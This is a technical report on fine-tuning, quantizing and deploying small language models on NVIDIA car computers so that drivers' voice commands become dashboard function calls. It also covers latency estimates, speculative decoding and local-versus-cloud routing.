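Removing half the model's parameters made almost no difference to how well it handled vehicle commands. LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning, so FEV would have had little reason to use the latter. The gaps between versions are too small to rank them. Sowti Khiabani and colleagues don't report how many commands they tested, but even with 1,000, chance alone could produce a gap of two or three points.

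The speech system in production at Mercedes-Benz had an accuracy of 0.75, at least nine points lower than the fine-tuned model's. That is promising, but the researchers don't say whether both systems were tested on the same commands. They also don't report a function-calling score from before the fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much it improved accuracy.

General knowledge declined much more. The original Phi-3 mini scored 0.70 on MMLU, and the smallest version ended at 0.32, when guessing would score about 0.25. Pruning caused most of the drop. The smallest version scored 0.42 before the training on vehicle commands, and that training and the switch to 4 bits lowered its score by another 0.10. A driver who wants to move the range display won't notice the loss, but it matters for FEV's longer-term plan to replace cloud functions, because a driver may also ask the cloud assistant about history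 or medicine.

The models were just about fast enough to use. A 30-token function call would take 4.4 seconds with the original model and 2.7 seconds with the smallest, not counting the time to process the command. The smallest model used about four of the processor's seven cores while answering. FEV doesn't mention pruning, and probably had less need for it because its DRIVE AGX computer has a graphics processor for such work.

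### How small the model and the dataset can be

FEV seems to have trained an even smaller model for cars before it turned to Phi-4-mini. A developer called baslak published *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Auto-FunctionCaller*, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters that turns English and German commands into function calls. The model's description gives a 2025 conference paper by FEV.io as the publication to cite. The developer is most likely Muhammed Emin Baslak, one of the three authors Springer Professional lists for the 2026 magazine article on small language models in vehicles.

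This model also learned from synthetic data, and it scored 0.84 on 2,074 test commands, with a margin of error of less than two percentage points either way. The average accuracy on the individual parts of a call was higher, at 0.94. The two figures are consistent, because a call with two or three parts, each right 94% of the time, is entirely right about 82 to 87% of the time if the errors are independent. A dashboard function with more settings therefore requires higher accuracy on each one for the whole call to be right as often.

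FEV's July 2026 announcement was about Phi-4-mini, so the Qwen model's accuracy can't be used as an estimate for the announced model. But the Qwen model makes it more likely that FEV reused earlier work to finish the dashboard configurator in "just a few weeks".

Google's FunctionGemma, with 270 million parameters, is the smallest model with published results for this kind of task. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) trained it to call 15 phone functions, including sending texts and setting the screen brightness. Their teacher model wrote about 300 commands for each function and another 5,000 that each needed several functions at once. A program then checked that every call used an existing function and contained the required settings in the right format. This produced about 9,500 examples, and they kept a tenth for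 testing. They used full fine-tuning, which takes little compute for a model this small.

Exact-match accuracy rose from 29.3% to 76.5%. The model chose the right function every time, so the remaining errors were all in the settings. For example, it got none of the phone calls right because it left out an optional setting that controls whether to dial at once or only show the number. When the researchers stopped counting omissions that the phone's software could repair as errors, accuracy rose to 100%. That measure is generous, since the text of an SMS is also an optional setting, and a function call that left it out would count as correct.

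Rezagholizadeh and Samiee also tested Google's own phone version of FunctionGemma, which Google had trained on seven other phone functions. It scored 90.3% on those but only 17.2% on the 15 new ones, worse than the general model it came from. They suspect that it kept answering with the functions it had been trained on. Training on both sets together largely solved the problem, and the model scored 76.5% on the new functions and 82.3% on Google's. A carmaker that adds dashboard functions after the sale should therefore keep its old training data and mix it with the new.

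Amazon's cloud company AWS and the chip designer Arm tried an even smaller dataset on an easier task, answering questions about a car's features. AWS's *Software-defined Vehicles, GenAI, IoT* describes how engineers fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using LoRA and 1,000 questions with short answers. An earlier set of 200 gave clearly worse results, though AWS doesn't say by how much. The finished model correctly answered 83% of questions taken from the same dataset. That would be a poor result if the model had already seen those questions in training, and AWS doesn't say whether it had.

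In *How Arm and AWS provide a pathway for the AI-defined vehicle*, Iodice, Raghavan and Marzani (2025) report that the system answered in 1 to 3 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer, compared with 8 to 19 seconds without Arm's optimized software. The demonstration shows that a small team can build a working assistant on modest hardware, but 1,000 examples may not be enough for function calls, where one wrong setting makes the answer wrong.

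BMW and Google Cloud automated the search for a suitable model and training method. An engineer chooses a base model, a dataset and a range of settings, and the pipeline records these choices so that anyone can repeat the run. It then compresses and fine-tunes the model, installs it on a simulated Android device in the cloud, and measures its memory use, speed and answer quality. After LoRA, the pipeline can also apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. Céline Laurent-Winter, who heads connected vehicle platforms at BMW, says that a round of changes now takes hours rather than days.

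Menzel and Kohl published the pipeline's code but no accuracy or speed results, so the best configuration for a BMW is still unknown. Some of their quality measures, such as ROUGE and BLEU, would also need replacing for a dashboard because they count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. A call with "right" instead of "left" would score well on both but put the range in the wrong place.

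### How training goes wrong

Drivers often don't speak in the tidy sentences that teacher models write. A driver might say "the, um, range thing, can that go left", and the speech recognizer might turn "range" into "orange". A model trained only on clean text may then choose the wrong item. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee acknowledge that their data lacks recognition errors, incomplete requests and unclear references. The real questions that Mercedes-Benz gave its teacher model should help with the wording, but they don't reproduce a recognizer's mistakes. A better method might be to have people read the synthetic commands aloud in a moving car, run the recordings through the car's own recognizer, and train on the transcripts.

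The teacher can also pair a command with the wrong call. For example, it might write "put the range on the left" but set the position to "right". The automatic check in the FunctionGemma project would accept this call because it tests only the form, and the name and settings are valid. Enough such errors would teach the model to confuse the two sides. A person or a second model has to compare at least a sample of the commands with their calls.

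Overfitting happens when a model learns the quirks of its examples instead of the task. Suppose the range appears on the left in nearly every training example. The model can lower its loss by answering "left" whenever it reads "range", and may keep doing so when a driver asks for the right. Repeating the same examples many times makes this worse. A typical sign is that the loss keeps falling on the training examples but starts to rise on unseen ones. The Mercedes-Benz researchers tried to prevent overfitting in full fine-tuning by going through the data only once and taking smaller steps. For a dashboard, a program can also pair every item with every position before the teacher model generates any text.

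A model trained on few refusals tends to call a function whatever the driver says. The Mercedes-Benz data had 50 ordinary commands for every impossible one, and the researchers don't report separately how the model handled the impossible ones. Their examples, such as a request to teleport to Hawaii, were also easy to recognize. Drivers are more likely to ask for something that sounds reasonable but that their car doesn't have, such as showing the range on the back window. Adding too many refusals, however, makes the model turn down commands it could carry out. The right mix probably depends on how often drivers ask for things the car can't do, which a carmaker can learn only from real use.

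Even a model with these faults can score well if the test commands are too similar to the training commands. If "put the range on the left" is in the training data and "please put the range on the left" is in the test, a correct answer is little evidence that the model can handle new wording. This happens easily when one teacher writes all the commands and an engineer sets some aside at random for testing. NVIDIA's *Text Curation* describes a NeMo tool that removes training text that also appears in the test data, but the tool could miss a reworded command. It is safer to keep all paraphrases of a command in the same set, either training or test, and to collect the test commands from drivers who have never seen the training data.

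## Running the model on the car's NVIDIA computer

A 4-bit version of Phi-4-mini should fit easily on either recent generation of DRIVE AGX. It could probably turn a dashboard command into a function call in about 0.8 seconds on the newer generation, Thor, but might take between one and four seconds on the older one, Orin. These are estimates based on the chips' specifications and NVIDIA's tests of similar models, because FEV has published no timings. FEV also hasn't named the chip generation, the number format or the runtime (the program that loads and runs the model).

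### Orin and Thor

On each chip, ordinary processor cores, a graphics processor (GPU) and other accelerators share one pool of memory. The GPU does most of a language model's computation because it can carry out thousands of multiplications at once. The specifications below are for the developer kits, which engineers use before a carmaker orders production boards. Most come from NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits*, but the power ratings come from NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Orin Development Platform* (2025) and an NVIDIA presentation on Thor (2025).

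| | DRIVE AGX Orin | DRIVE AGX Thor |
|---|---|---|
| GPU generation | Ampere | Blackwell |
| Peak rate at 8 bits | 254 TOPS | 1,000 TOPS |
| Peak rate at 4 bits | None given | 2,000 trillion operations per second |
| Memory | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 200 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Number formats for language models | 16-bit floating point, 8-bit and 4-bit integers | The same, plus 8-bit and 4-bit floating point |
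| Power of the whole kit | 200 W | 350 W |

TOPS means trillion operations per second, and memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can move from memory each second. Thor has about four times Orin's peak computing rate but only 37% more bandwidth, so its advantage is large for the parts of a language model's work limited by computing rate and small for those limited by bandwidth.

A language model can't use the full peak rates. Of Orin's 254 TOPS, 87 come from separate deep learning accelerators, which leaves 167 for the GPU. The rates probably also assume sparsity, which means setting half the parameters to zero so that the GPU can skip them. NVIDIA labels the 4-bit rate of Jetson AGX Thor, a closely related computer for robots, as sparse, and that rate of 2,070 trillion operations per second is almost the same as the car version's. Without sparsity, a model such as Phi-4-mini would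 get at most half the sparse rate.

### Fitting the model into memory

Microsoft publishes Phi-4-mini with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter, so its 3.8 billion parameters take up 7.6 GB. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, which cuts this to 3.8 GB at 8 bits and 1.9 GB at 4 bits.

A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups and stores a scale for each group. If the largest number in a group is 0.35 and the integers run from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.05. A parameter of 0.30 becomes 6 × 0.05, which is exact, but 0.12 becomes 2 × 0.05, or 0.10. Most of these errors have little effect, but together they can change a close decision between "left" and "right". NVIDIA's software reduces this effect with a method called AWQ, which finds the parameters that multiply the largest inputs and scales them to reduce their rounding errors.

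The Mercedes-Benz models handled vehicle commands well with 4-bit parameters, so four bits are probably enough for a dashboard. A carmaker should still run its accuracy tests on the quantized model, because drivers will use that version.

In practice, the 4-bit model takes up more than 1.9 GB. According to NVIDIA, its earlier toolkit for cars, the DriveOS LLM SDK, keeps the model's last step at 16 bits when it uses 4-bit floating point. This step computes the token probabilities with the shared token table, whose 615 million parameters take up 1.2 GB at 16 bits. The other 3.2 billion parameters need about 1.8 GB including their scales, for a total of 3.0 GB.

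The software also has to store the keys and values of earlier tokens. For each token, Phi-4-mini needs:

2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 values × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

The first 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. A 1,500-token prompt and a 60-token answer would together take about 0.2 GB. Newer NVIDIA software can store the keys and values at 8 bits, which halves the memory they need, but the saving hardly matters for such a short prompt.

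NVIDIA's installation guide requires free memory equal to the size of the model plus 2 GB, as Park (2026) notes in *TensorRT Edge-LLM으로 DGX Spark에서 Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 실행하기*, a Korean summary of an NVIDIA tutorial. The 4-bit model would therefore need about 5 GB, less than a sixth of Orin's memory, and the 16-bit model less than 10 GB. So FEV doesn't have to quantize the model just to fit it in memory, at least on a computer with as much memory as the developer kit.

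A voice assistant also needs models to recognize and generate speech. NVIDIA's *Build Next-Gen Physical AI with Edge‑First LLMs for Autonomous Vehicles and Robotics* describes software that can run Alibaba's speech models on the same chip. At 16 bits, a recognizer with 0.6 billion parameters takes up 1.2 GB and a speech generator with 1.7 billion takes up 3.4 GB. Together they would need more memory than the 4-bit version of Phi-4-mini.

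### Why reading and writing have different limits

The model works in two phases, first reading the whole prompt and then writing the answer.

During the first phase, the GPU processes many prompt tokens in parallel. It can load a parameter from memory once and use it for all of them, so the main limit is how fast it can calculate. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which for a prompt of 1,500 tokens gives:

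2 × 3.8 billion × 1,500 = 11.4 trillion operations

During the second phase, the GPU has to load all the parameters again for every new token, because it can't start on a token before it has the previous one. It does so little with each parameter that it spends most of the time waiting for memory. This sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

With 4-bit parameters, the GPU reads about 3.2 GB per token, including 0.2 GB of stored keys and values. The table shows the resulting limits, with the token table kept at 16 bits throughout.

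| Bits per parameter | Size of the model | Limit on Orin | Limit on Thor | 60 tokens on Orin | 60 tokens on Thor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 GB | 26 tokens/s | 35 tokens/s | 2.3 s | 1.7 s |
| 8 | 4.4 GB | 43 tokens/s | 59 tokens/s | 1.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 4 | 3.0 GB | 62 tokens/s | 85 tokens/s | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |

Speed is therefore the stronger reason to quantize. On an Orin computer, going from 16 bits to 4 saves more than a second per command, while switching from Orin to Thor at 4 bits saves only 0.3 seconds on the answer. Either chip should easily exceed the 7 to 11 tokens per second that the ordinary processor reached in the Mercedes-Benz experiment.

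### NVIDIA's measurements

NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* is the best available check on these limits, although it covers models of a similar size and not Phi-4-mini. NVIDIA ran the models on a Jetson AGX Thor developer kit with TensorRT Edge-LLM, its software for running language models on car and robot computers. The results below are for one request at a time with default settings. NVIDIA tested Qwen3-4B with version 0.4.0 of the software and the other models with version 0.7.0.

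| Model | Number format | Prompt | Time to read the prompt | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit integer | 364 tokens | 116 ms | 76 tokens/s |
| Qwen3-4B | NVFP4 | 364 tokens | 23 ms | 90 tokens/s |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | NVFP4 | 383 tokens | 127 ms | 65 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.5-2B | NVFP4 | 753 tokens | 14 ms | 111 tokens/s |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NVFP4 | 370 tokens | 14 ms | 170 tokens/s |

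NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format. Its non-negative values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and each group of 16 numbers shares a scale. The values are closer together near zero, where most parameters are. In the earlier example, NVFP4 would store 0.12 as about 0.117, which is closer than the integer format's 0.10. But it would store 0.30 as 0.35, because the format has no value between 4 and 6.

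The main advantage of NVFP4 is that Blackwell GPUs can multiply NVFP4 numbers directly. 4-bit integers also save memory, but the GPU has to convert them to 16 bits first and then calculate at the slower 16-bit rate. For Qwen3-4B, NVFP4 made reading the prompt five times as fast as with 4-bit integers, but writing only 18% faster, since the GPU loads about the same number of bytes in both formats. Orin belongs to the older Ampere generation and can't use NVFP4.

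Models in the same 4-bit format can still differ in how quickly they start to respond. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B took more than five times as long as Qwen3-4B to process a prompt of nearly the same length, although both used NVFP4. Nemotron replaces many attention layers with a different design that stores less context, and NVIDIA's software was probably less well optimized for that design. Nemotron's GPU memory use peaked at 3.6 GB, so the estimate for Phi-4-mini is at least in the right range.

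Phi-4-mini has a more conventional design and is close to Qwen3-4B in size. At Qwen3-4B's speeds with NVFP4, reading 1,500 tokens would take 0.09 seconds and writing 60 would take 0.7 seconds, for a total of about 0.8 seconds. With 4-bit integers, the total would be about 1.3 seconds. Phi-4-mini might write slightly more slowly than Qwen3-4B because it has a larger token table to load for each token it writes.

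Orin is harder to estimate because NVIDIA's benchmarks don't include it. Halving its GPU's 167 TOPS once for sparsity and again for 16-bit calculation leaves about 42 trillion operations per second. At that rate, Orin would process the prompt in 0.27 seconds. But when Thor used 4-bit integers, it took about ten times as long as the same calculation predicts. If Orin were equally inefficient, it would need 2.7 seconds. Generating the answer adds another second, so the total could be about 1.2 to 3.7 seconds.

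An engineer can avoid most of this wait by putting the function list at the start of the prompt. The list is the same for every command, so the software can process it once and keep its keys and values in memory. If only the last 100 tokens are new, Orin would process them in less than 0.2 seconds even in the slow case, and the total would fall to little more than a second.

For in-car assistants, NVIDIA recommends a response time under 500 milliseconds and a generation speed above 30 tokens per second. NVIDIA doesn't say whether the response time runs to the first word or to the end of the answer. A spoken reply can begin with the first few words, but the dashboard can't change until the function call is complete. At 30 tokens per second, a 60-token call would take two seconds, which may feel slow for a dashboard even though that speed is fine for conversation. Using shorter function names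 and leaving out the spoken confirmation would reduce the delay.

NVIDIA's more recent results are mostly for larger models or different tasks. Daws (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* that Jetson Thor cut the running time of an industry test for AI agents by a factor of 6.4. Each task in that test takes many rounds of work, while a simple dashboard command takes only one.

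### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets around the memory limit by producing several tokens each time the GPU loads the model. A much smaller draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. The main model accepts the tokens before the first wrong one, which it replaces with its own. The answer should be as good as without the draft model, because the main model checks every token.

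This should suit function calls. After `place_item(item="range"`, the next few tokens are nearly always `, position="`, which even a tiny model can predict. The only predictions that need the main model are the few that depend on what the driver wants.

In NVIDIA's tests on Jetson Thor, EAGLE-3, a method in which a second model guesses tokens for the main model to check, raised the speed of Llama-3.1-8B from 55 to 189 tokens per second. Both models used NVFP4, and the main model produced about five tokens per pass. With 4-bit integers, the speed rose by only about 60%, probably because checking several guesses takes more calculation, which the GPU does more slowly in this format. Orin would therefore probably gain less than Thor. Smaller models also gain less, and Qwen3-1.7B became 1.8 times as fast with NVFP4.

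Park reports a similar range for DSpark, a newer method. With DSpark, a model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active per token) generated text 1.45 to 1.73 times as fast on NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer. The delay before the first token hardly changed, since the technique only speeds up generation. NVIDIA's *Frontier Reasoning Reaches the Edge* reports a much larger speedup, up to 6.28 times, but that includes gains from NVFP4 as well as speculative decoding.

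If FEV doubled the writing speed this way, a 60-token answer on Thor would take 0.35 seconds instead of 0.7, but FEV would first need a draft model. NVIDIA's *Supported Models* lists ready-made ones for Llama and Qwen but none for Phi, and a draft model trained on ordinary text might guess FEV's function calls badly. FEV could train its own on the synthetic commands it already has.

### From the trained model to the car

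TensorRT Edge-LLM is open source, and NVIDIA also includes it in DriveOS, the operating software for DRIVE AGX. Its predecessor, the DriveOS LLM SDK, supported both Orin and Thor and followed much the same procedure. Jetson AI Lab's *TensorRT Edge-LLM on Jetson* demonstrates the newer version on NVIDIA's robot computers. For a fine-tuned model, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Quantize. On a workstation, the engineer adds the LoRA correction to the original parameters and converts the result to a 4-bit format. The tutorial recommends a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory.
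2. Export. The software converts the model to ONNX, a file format that describes the calculations without tying them to a particular chip. The older SDK combined this step with quantization.
3. Build. On the target computer, TensorRT turns the ONNX file into an engine, a version optimized for that exact type of GPU. An engine built on Thor won't load on Orin.
4. Run. A small C++ program loads the engine, splits the text into tokens, generates the answer and turns it back into text. It doesn't need Python, which saves memory and leaves fewer parts that can fail.
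5. Measure. The engineer times prompts of realistic length, records the peak memory use and repeats the accuracy test from before quantization.

The engineer has to set the maximum prompt length before building the engine. The tutorial's example for Thor allows 1,024 tokens, which would be too few for the 1,500-token prompt in the estimates above. A higher limit reserves more memory, so it makes sense to decide on the list of functions first. A carmaker that uses Orin in its cheaper cars and Thor in its expensive ones would have to build and test a separate engine for each chip.

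By October 2026 NVIDIA had simplified the process further. In version 0.11.1, one command downloads a supported model, builds the engine and opens a chat. Engineers can try this on a DGX Spark, but must rebuild the engine when they move to the car's computer. With a supported model, getting a first version to run is now a small part of the project.

In June 2026, however, shortly before FEV's announcement, NVIDIA's list included Phi-4-multimodal-instruct but not Phi-4-mini-instruct. The older SDK launched with only Llama and Qwen models. This is probably a small obstacle. NVIDIA says its list isn't comprehensive, and Phi-4-Multimodal is built around Phi-4-mini, so the software can already handle the kinds of layers Phi-4-mini uses. FEV would still have to adapt the export, because NVIDIA's version permanently merges the image LoRA module into the language model, and a text-only dashboard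 doesn't need that module.

FEV probably used TensorRT Edge-LLM as its runtime, since NVIDIA made it to run language models in machines such as cars. Bosch has used it in a similar project. According to NVIDIA's *Accelerating LLM and VLM Inference for Automotive and Robotics*, Bosch worked with Microsoft and NVIDIA on a cockpit assistant that runs speech recognition, a language model and speech output in the car, and works with larger models in the cloud. If FEV used another runtime, NVIDIA's benchmarks may overstate the speed of its dashboard, because a less optimized program could be several times slower on the same chip.

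### Sharing the computer with driving software

All these estimates assume that nothing else is running on the chip. That may be true in a demonstration car, but a carmaker that has paid for Thor will probably want to use it for automated driving too. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, a driving model with 2 billion parameters. On DRIVE AGX Thor, it turns camera images into a planned path in 160 to 190 milliseconds. A car has to update its path several times a second, so such a model could keep the GPU busy for most of the drive.

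The two models would compete for memory bandwidth as well as computing time. If the driving software used half the bandwidth, the limit for Phi-4-mini on Thor would fall from 85 to about 42 tokens per second, and a 60-token answer would take 1.4 seconds instead of 0.7. The driver might not mind that delay, but slowing the driving software would be much more serious. A request to move the range display must never delay the planning of a path around a cyclist, so the driving software needs guaranteed resources, and the language model can use only what is left.

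One solution is a separate computer for the assistant, which NVIDIA calls an AI Box. It connects to the existing infotainment system and reserves its memory bandwidth for AI. NVIDIA offers designs based on Orin and on Thor, and ThunderSoft, a Chinese software company, is building one on Orin with TensorRT Edge-LLM. The box keeps the assistant separate from the driving software, and the carmaker can update it independently. However, every car needs an additional computer.

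The other solution is to run the assistant and the driving software on a single Thor chip. DriveOS can divide the chip into virtual machines, each with its own operating system, so that a crash in the assistant doesn't bring down the driving software. NVIDIA says that Thor also has hardware and software protection against interference between the two. But virtual machines don't add bandwidth, so the carmaker would have to measure the assistant's speed while the driving software is under its heaviest load.

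FEV doesn't say what else was running when it observed "strong real-time performance". If the dashboard configurator was the only program running, the same model could be noticeably slower in a production car, where it would share the computer with other software.

### Heat and start-up time

A GPU slows down when it gets too hot, to prevent damage. NVIDIA specifies its in-car Thor kit for temperatures up to 45°C, and the laboratory version only up to 35°C. The inside of a car parked in the summer sun can get hotter than 45°C, so a production computer needs a wider temperature range and better cooling than the kit. NVIDIA warns that speeds in production may differ from its benchmarks depending on power settings and cooling.

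Phi-4-mini would add little heat, because it works for about a second per command and is then idle. The 350 W rating is for the whole Thor kit under load, not for a voice assistant alone. Driving software that runs for hours produces much more heat, which could slow the assistant down on a hot day if both run on the same chip.

The start-up delay may be more noticeable, because many drivers would want to change the display just after they get in, when the computer may still be loading the model. NVIDIA gives no start-up time for DRIVE AGX. Both kits use UFS flash storage, which can typically deliver one to two gigabytes per second. At that rate, loading the 4-bit model would take 1.5 to 3 seconds, compared with about 4 to 8 seconds for the 16-bit version. The operating system has to start before the model loads, and the software then has to process the function list before it can answer quickly.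 A carmaker could hide much of this delay by starting the computer when the driver unlocks the car.

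## From a spoken command to a changed dashboard, with and without a connection

On a Thor computer with nothing else running, a dashboard like FEV's could probably change about 1.6 seconds after the driver stops speaking, and none of the steps needs a network. FEV has said that a small language model in the car processes the spoken command and the dashboard then changes, but not whether the model produces function calls or whether other software checks them. Standard engineering practice suggests what the steps FEV hasn't described would be, though its system may differ.

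### One command, step by step

Suppose a driver presses the voice button and says "show my range larger and hide the music". If a song is playing, the car's software subtracts the sound it is sending to the loudspeakers from the microphone signal, which leaves mostly the driver's voice. The software also has to detect the end of the command, usually by waiting for about half a second of silence. A shorter wait makes the car respond faster, but it could cut off a driver who pauses after "larger", and the music would stay on the screen.

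The speech recognizer can start while the driver is still talking, so little work remains when the driver stops. Engineers can also give it a list of expected words, such as the names of dashboard items, to make it less likely to transcribe "range" as "orange".

A small program then builds the prompt from the list of functions, the transcript and the current state of the dashboard. The state might look like this:

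```
range: visible, medium, left
map:   visible, large, centre
music: visible, medium, right
```

The model needs the state because "larger" is relative. The range display is medium, so the next size up is large. If it were already large, the right response would be to tell the driver so. "Hide the music" is also slightly ambiguous, since a driver might use it to mean "stop the song", but the visible music panel makes the literal meaning more likely. The model should therefore produce two function calls:

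```
set_size(item="range", size="large")
hide_item(item="music")
```

The first call specifies the final size rather than "one size larger", so the display still ends up at the right size if a fault makes the software carry out the call twice.

An ordinary program with fixed rules then checks the calls. It looks up the function names and settings in a list, confirms that the driver is allowed to change these items and works out whether the new layout fits on the screen. It has to check both calls together because the larger range display, requested first, may fit only once the music panel is gone. It can also fix small errors, such as by changing "big" to "large", but if the item is missing, the car should ask the driver. These rules can't catch a valid call that isn't what the driver wanted, so the car also needs a quick way to undo the last change.

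If the calls pass, the program that controls the dashboard carries them out and reports whether it succeeded. The spoken confirmation should be a fixed phrase triggered by that report. If the language model instead wrote "Done" along with the calls, the driver might hear it even though the change had failed.

The times below are estimates for Thor. The language model's time assumes a 1,500-token prompt and 60 tokens of output, about enough for two function calls in JSON. Where FEV hasn't described a step, the one given here is standard practice.

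| Step | What FEV has said | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of the command | Nothing | 0.5 s |
| Finishing speech recognition | The system processes speech | 0.2 s |
| Building the prompt | Nothing | Under 0.01 s |
| Running the language model | A small language model runs in the car | 0.8 s |
| Checking the calls | Nothing | Under 0.01 s |
| Carrying out the calls and redrawing the screen | The model "dynamically updates the dashboard" | 0.1 s |
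| Starting the spoken confirmation | Only a general interest in two-way communication | 0.3 s |

On Thor, the display changes after about 1.6 seconds, and the confirmation starts 0.3 seconds later. On Orin, the display would change after about 2 seconds if the software has already processed the function list, and after up to about 4.5 seconds if it hasn't. The language model accounts for only half of the delay on Thor, so when FEV or a competitor publishes a response time, it will matter whether it is measured from the driver's last word or from when the model receives the prompt.

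### Why the model should only make requests

FEV says its AI functions run as "modular software services" in the vehicle. A software service is a separate program that does one job and communicates with others through a fixed set of messages. The speech recognizer and the language model could be separate services, so the rest of the dashboard would keep working if the model crashed.

One drawback of this arrangement is that the services must use compatible messages. If an update renames the "music" panel to "media", a model trained on the old name may keep outputting "music", which no longer matches any panel. The carmaker has to update the services together or keep the old name as an alias.

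FEV's wording covers only the AI functions, so it's unclear whether the dashboard is a separate service that receives requests or the language model changes it more directly. A demonstration can work either way, but a production car should use requests. Engineers can't test every text a language model might produce, but they can test every call on the short list that a dashboard service would accept. The same service can also process touches on the screen, so a rule such as "never hide the speed" is needed in only one place.

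*Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026) describes the same problem in a voice assistant for people who supervise self-driving racing cars. An operator can phrase an order in many ways, but the car accepts only a limited set of commands, such as starting, stopping or driving to the pit lane.

The separation matters more when a voice command affects how the car drives. *AI in the car*, from the German supplier Bosch, describes a driver who joins a Microsoft Teams call by voice, which prompts the car to switch on adaptive cruise control. That system controls the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. A language model should at most be able to request adaptive cruise control, and the driver-assistance software should refuse if, for example, a sensor is dirty. Bosch doesn't explain how it divides responsibility between the two.

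### Adding text, gestures and camera images

FEV also wants people to use text and gestures. Typed text is simple to add because it can go straight into the prompt without speech recognition.

A gesture that always means the same thing doesn't need the language model either. If a swipe to the right always hides the music, the vision software can produce `hide_item(item="music")` itself and send it to the same checking program as a voice command. This would be faster than speaking, but a passenger reaching for a drink might trigger it by accident.

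Combining pointing with speech requires accurate timing. Suppose the driver says "hide that" while pointing at the music panel. The speech recognizer records the word "that" at 0.4 seconds into the command. The vision software records a hand pointing at the music panel from 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, with 90% confidence. Since the times overlap, a small program can add the line "the driver is pointing at: music" to the prompt, and the remaining steps stay the same. If the confidence is only 50% and the map is right next to the music panel, the car should ask which one the driver means. The vision software runs while the driver is speaking, so the gesture should add almost no delay.

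### The best case for local, cloud and combined processing

Local processing suits dashboard commands because the car already has all the information the model needs. The response time doesn't depend on the signal, and cabin recordings never have to leave the vehicle. According to Le Fil IA's *Mercedes lance une IA embarquée qui fonctionne même sans réseau* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article by the French site 01net, Mercedes customers' most common requests concern navigation, radio, ventilation and phone calls. A local model can interpret all of these, although navigation works better with live traffic data and phone calls need a network.

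A cloud model is the better choice for a request such as "plan a charging stop with a restaurant that serves healthy food for the children". The answer depends on which chargers are free and which restaurants are open, and a larger model is more likely to choose a good combination. The carmaker can also improve a cloud model for every customer at once, including those whose cars have no AI computer.

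With a good connection, the cloud may be faster than the local model. If the round trip takes 0.1 seconds and the data centre generates 200 tokens per second, a 60-token function call would arrive in about half a second, compared with 0.8 seconds for the local model on Thor. The main advantage of local processing is therefore that the delay stays about the same everywhere. On a weak signal, the cloud might take several seconds to respond or not respond at all.

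Combining the two lets the car handle a mixed request such as "show my range larger and find a charger that's free". The display changes right away, while the search can take longer. But the carmaker then has to maintain two models that should behave alike, plus the software that chooses between them.

### How a router chooses

A router is the software that sends each request to the local model or the cloud. The simplest version sends any request containing words like "weather" or "traffic" to the cloud. It's fast, but it would also send "hide the weather", which is only a dashboard command. A small classifier, trained on a few thousand labelled requests, should make fewer such mistakes.

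Engineers can also leave the choice to the local language model by adding a function such as `ask_cloud` to its list, which the model calls whenever no vehicle function fits. This requires no separate classifier, but every cloud request has to wait for the local model, which would add a few tenths of a second on Thor. The car could avoid the wait by sending every request to both models at once, but then every command would leave the car and the carmaker would pay for cloud answers it doesn't use.

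*Adaptive Edge-Cloud Inference for Speech-to-Action Systems Using ASR and Large Language Models* (2025) presents ASTA, a system for controlling connected devices by voice. ASTA always recognizes speech on the device, then chooses between a small local model and a cloud model using measurements such as processor workload, device temperature and network delay. A rule-based program checks the resulting command and repairs it if necessary.

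Measurements like these would help when a car's computer is busy or hot, but they don't show whether a question needs live information. A car's router should probably check the request first, and consider workload and signal only when either model could handle it.

Sending a factual question such as "is the motorway clear?" to the local model is a worse routing mistake than sending a dashboard command to the cloud. The local model may generate a plausible but made-up answer, while the misrouted command is briefly delayed at worst, as long as the local model takes over when the connection fails. If the router has low confidence about where to send a factual question, it should default to the cloud. If there's no connection, the car should tell the driver that the information is unavailable.

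### When the connection drops in mid-request

Suppose a driver says "show my range larger and find a pharmacy that's still open", then enters a tunnel half a second after the car sends the search. The local model has already changed the dashboard or will do so shortly, but the pharmacy results haven't arrived.

At first, the car can't distinguish a slow answer from a lost one, so engineers have to set a time limit, perhaps two seconds, after which the local model takes over. If the car has stored maps, it can tell the driver there's a pharmacy 3 km ahead but that it can't check the opening hours.

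This works only if the car still has the request. If the cloud also does the speech recognition, the car may have only a recording, which it can't use without its own recognizer. Recognizing speech in the car, as ASTA does on its devices, makes the fallback much simpler. The local model also needs the recent conversation. If the cloud model suggested two restaurants before the tunnel and the driver now says "take me to the second one", the local model can't help unless the car kept the list.

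The cloud's answer may still arrive when the car leaves the tunnel 40 seconds later. By then, the driver may have passed the exit or accepted the other pharmacy. *Risk-Adaptive Edge–Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a safeguard for a harder version of this problem, in which a cloud model advises a self-driving car. The car checks whether the advice is recent enough, the confidence is high enough and the manoeuvre is physically possible. A voice assistant would only need to number each request, discard answers to requests the driver has replaced, and recheck the route from the car's current position.

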